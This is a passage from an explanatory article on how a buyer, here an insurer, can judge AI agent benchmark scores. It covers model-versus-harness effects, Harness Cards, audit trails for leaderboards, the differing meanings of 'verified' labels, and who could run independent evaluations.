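Many buyers won't care whether the model or the harness produces the result. The insurer, for example, just wants its claims sorted correctly. If it will use A's product exactly as tested, it needs only the system score on its own claims and could skip the grid.

The 84% score stops being reliable when either the model or the harness changes. If the insurer licenses A's model and runs it in its own software, it should expect a score closer to 74% than 84%. If A switches to a cheaper model, the 84% doesn't measure the new system, even though the product's name stays the same. However, the grid shows that one other model does almost as well in A's harness, which suggests that the product doesn't depend on A's particular model.

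It also helps in negotiations. If A will run the rival's model in its harness, the insurer can ask for whichever model is cheaper and lose about one point, a difference its tests can't distinguish from zero. If A sells its model and harness only together, the insurer knows it is paying mainly for the harness.

The model and the harness both change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that the assumptions built into a harness go out of date as models improve, so a harness that adds ten points today may add less to next year's model. The insurer should ask for notice of any change to either one and rerun its private claims through the system each time.

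### Three kinds of disclosure

Buyers could skip some of this work if vendors and leaderboards published more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues have proposed the Harness Card, a form with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under "scheduling", a vendor would state how its system retries, delegates and stops. A completed card for A's product would show the three attempts and the vote.

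A card can leave out details needed to reproduce a result. The paper's sample card has seven lines, while the full specification for the same harness has 25. The card has no line for the number of variants the vendor tried or for the limit on output tokens per call, although the limit of 4,096 in the paper's experiment probably lowered the scores. The paper acknowledges that disclosure alone may not stop someone from choosing a harness in bad faith.

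*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, is about faults in benchmarks. Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, each score should come with the results of a manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

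The second score is a particularly good idea because it needs no new runs, only a list of the sound tasks. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken without publishing which tasks it had labelled as broken. With those labels, anyone who had a model's results for each task could have rescored it in minutes. The cleaner set would be smaller, so the margin of error on the difference between two systems' scores would grow from about 3.2 points to 3.9, if the systems got different results on 20% of tasks.

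Ganhotra's rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but the announcement did not describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test. An audit trail would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the company that wrote it. The items in the rule concern the benchmark, so a vendor could satisfy all of them without naming the harness. Buyers therefore also need the Harness Card and the traces. Terminal-Bench already requires traces for every passing run on its leaderboard.

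A "verified" label means different things on different sites. On Hugging Face, developers store scores in their models' folders, and the site collects them into leaderboards. *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* says the "verified" field shows whether someone has independently verified the result. *Evaluation Results* gives a narrower condition for the badge, which requires a valid token proving that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's servers with a tool called Inspect AI. The token is good evidence of where and how a run took place, but it doesn't rule out a weak grader, contamination or reporting only the best of many runs.

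Almost nobody seems to use the field. Vidraft checked the 44 official Hugging Face leaderboards that had entries on 22 October 2026 and found that none of the 1,108 entries had it set, a figure that Blanco reported and that has been widely repeated. The total is plausible, since OpenEvals' *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* listed 893 entries in early September, and anyone can repeat the count through Hugging Face's public interface. The finding means that no developer had supplied the proof, not that anyone had checked the scores and found them false.

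Vidraft has a stake in these boards, since it held first place on 11 of the 44. In September it had publicised five first places for its Darwin-180B-RSI model (이, 2026, *비드래프트 '다윈-180B-RSI', 허깅페이스 5개 벤치마크 1위*, in Korean). But its audit counts against its own results, which makes the figure more believable. Vidraft also acknowledged that some of its leads were tiny. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, it led by 0.12 points, with a standard error of about 0.42. Even in a paired comparison, that lead would be statistically significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 55 questions.

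The EvalEval Coalition, a group that collects evaluation results, uses "verified" in almost the opposite sense. In *Get a verified checkmark*, it promises the mark to organisations that submit results from their own accounts, so a verified score there is one that certainly came from the vendor. Buyers should find out what a "verified" label covers.

### Who could do the independent runs

Any of several groups could run these checks for the insurer, and each has interests of its own:

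- **Academic teams** publish their methods and often their traces. HAL is mainly a university project, but its paper also lists researchers at Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell access to models. That is a reason to look at the published logs, not evidence of bias.
- **Government institutes** don't sell models. Britain's AI Security Institute is working with EvalEval on reproducible results, according to Ghosh (2026), in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*. But such institutes may depend on vendors for early access, and they are unlikely to test claims-triage software.
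- **Commercial testers** can work quickly and on the buyer's own tasks. The insurer should ask whether the vendors it is considering are also the tester's customers.
- **Companies that sell harnesses or tools**, such as Augment Code and Cursor, produce useful comparisons, but they profit when their own product wins or when a rival's benchmark looks unreliable.
- **Hosting platforms** can provide the machines and keep the records. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, describes testing six open models on long engineering tasks entirely on Hugging Face's servers, traces included. Hugging Face may not stay neutral, however. Nvidia, which also develops models, was in talks to buy it for about $13 billion in August 2026, according to a Business Insider story relayed by 이 (2026), in *엔비디아, AI 플랫폼 ‘허깅페이스’ 인수 추진*.

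The insurer's own staff know the claims best and can keep them private. But staff who recommended the vendor may also have a conflict of interest if they run the test. It would be better for another team to choose the claims and to write down, before the first run, the score below which the insurer would reject the vendor.
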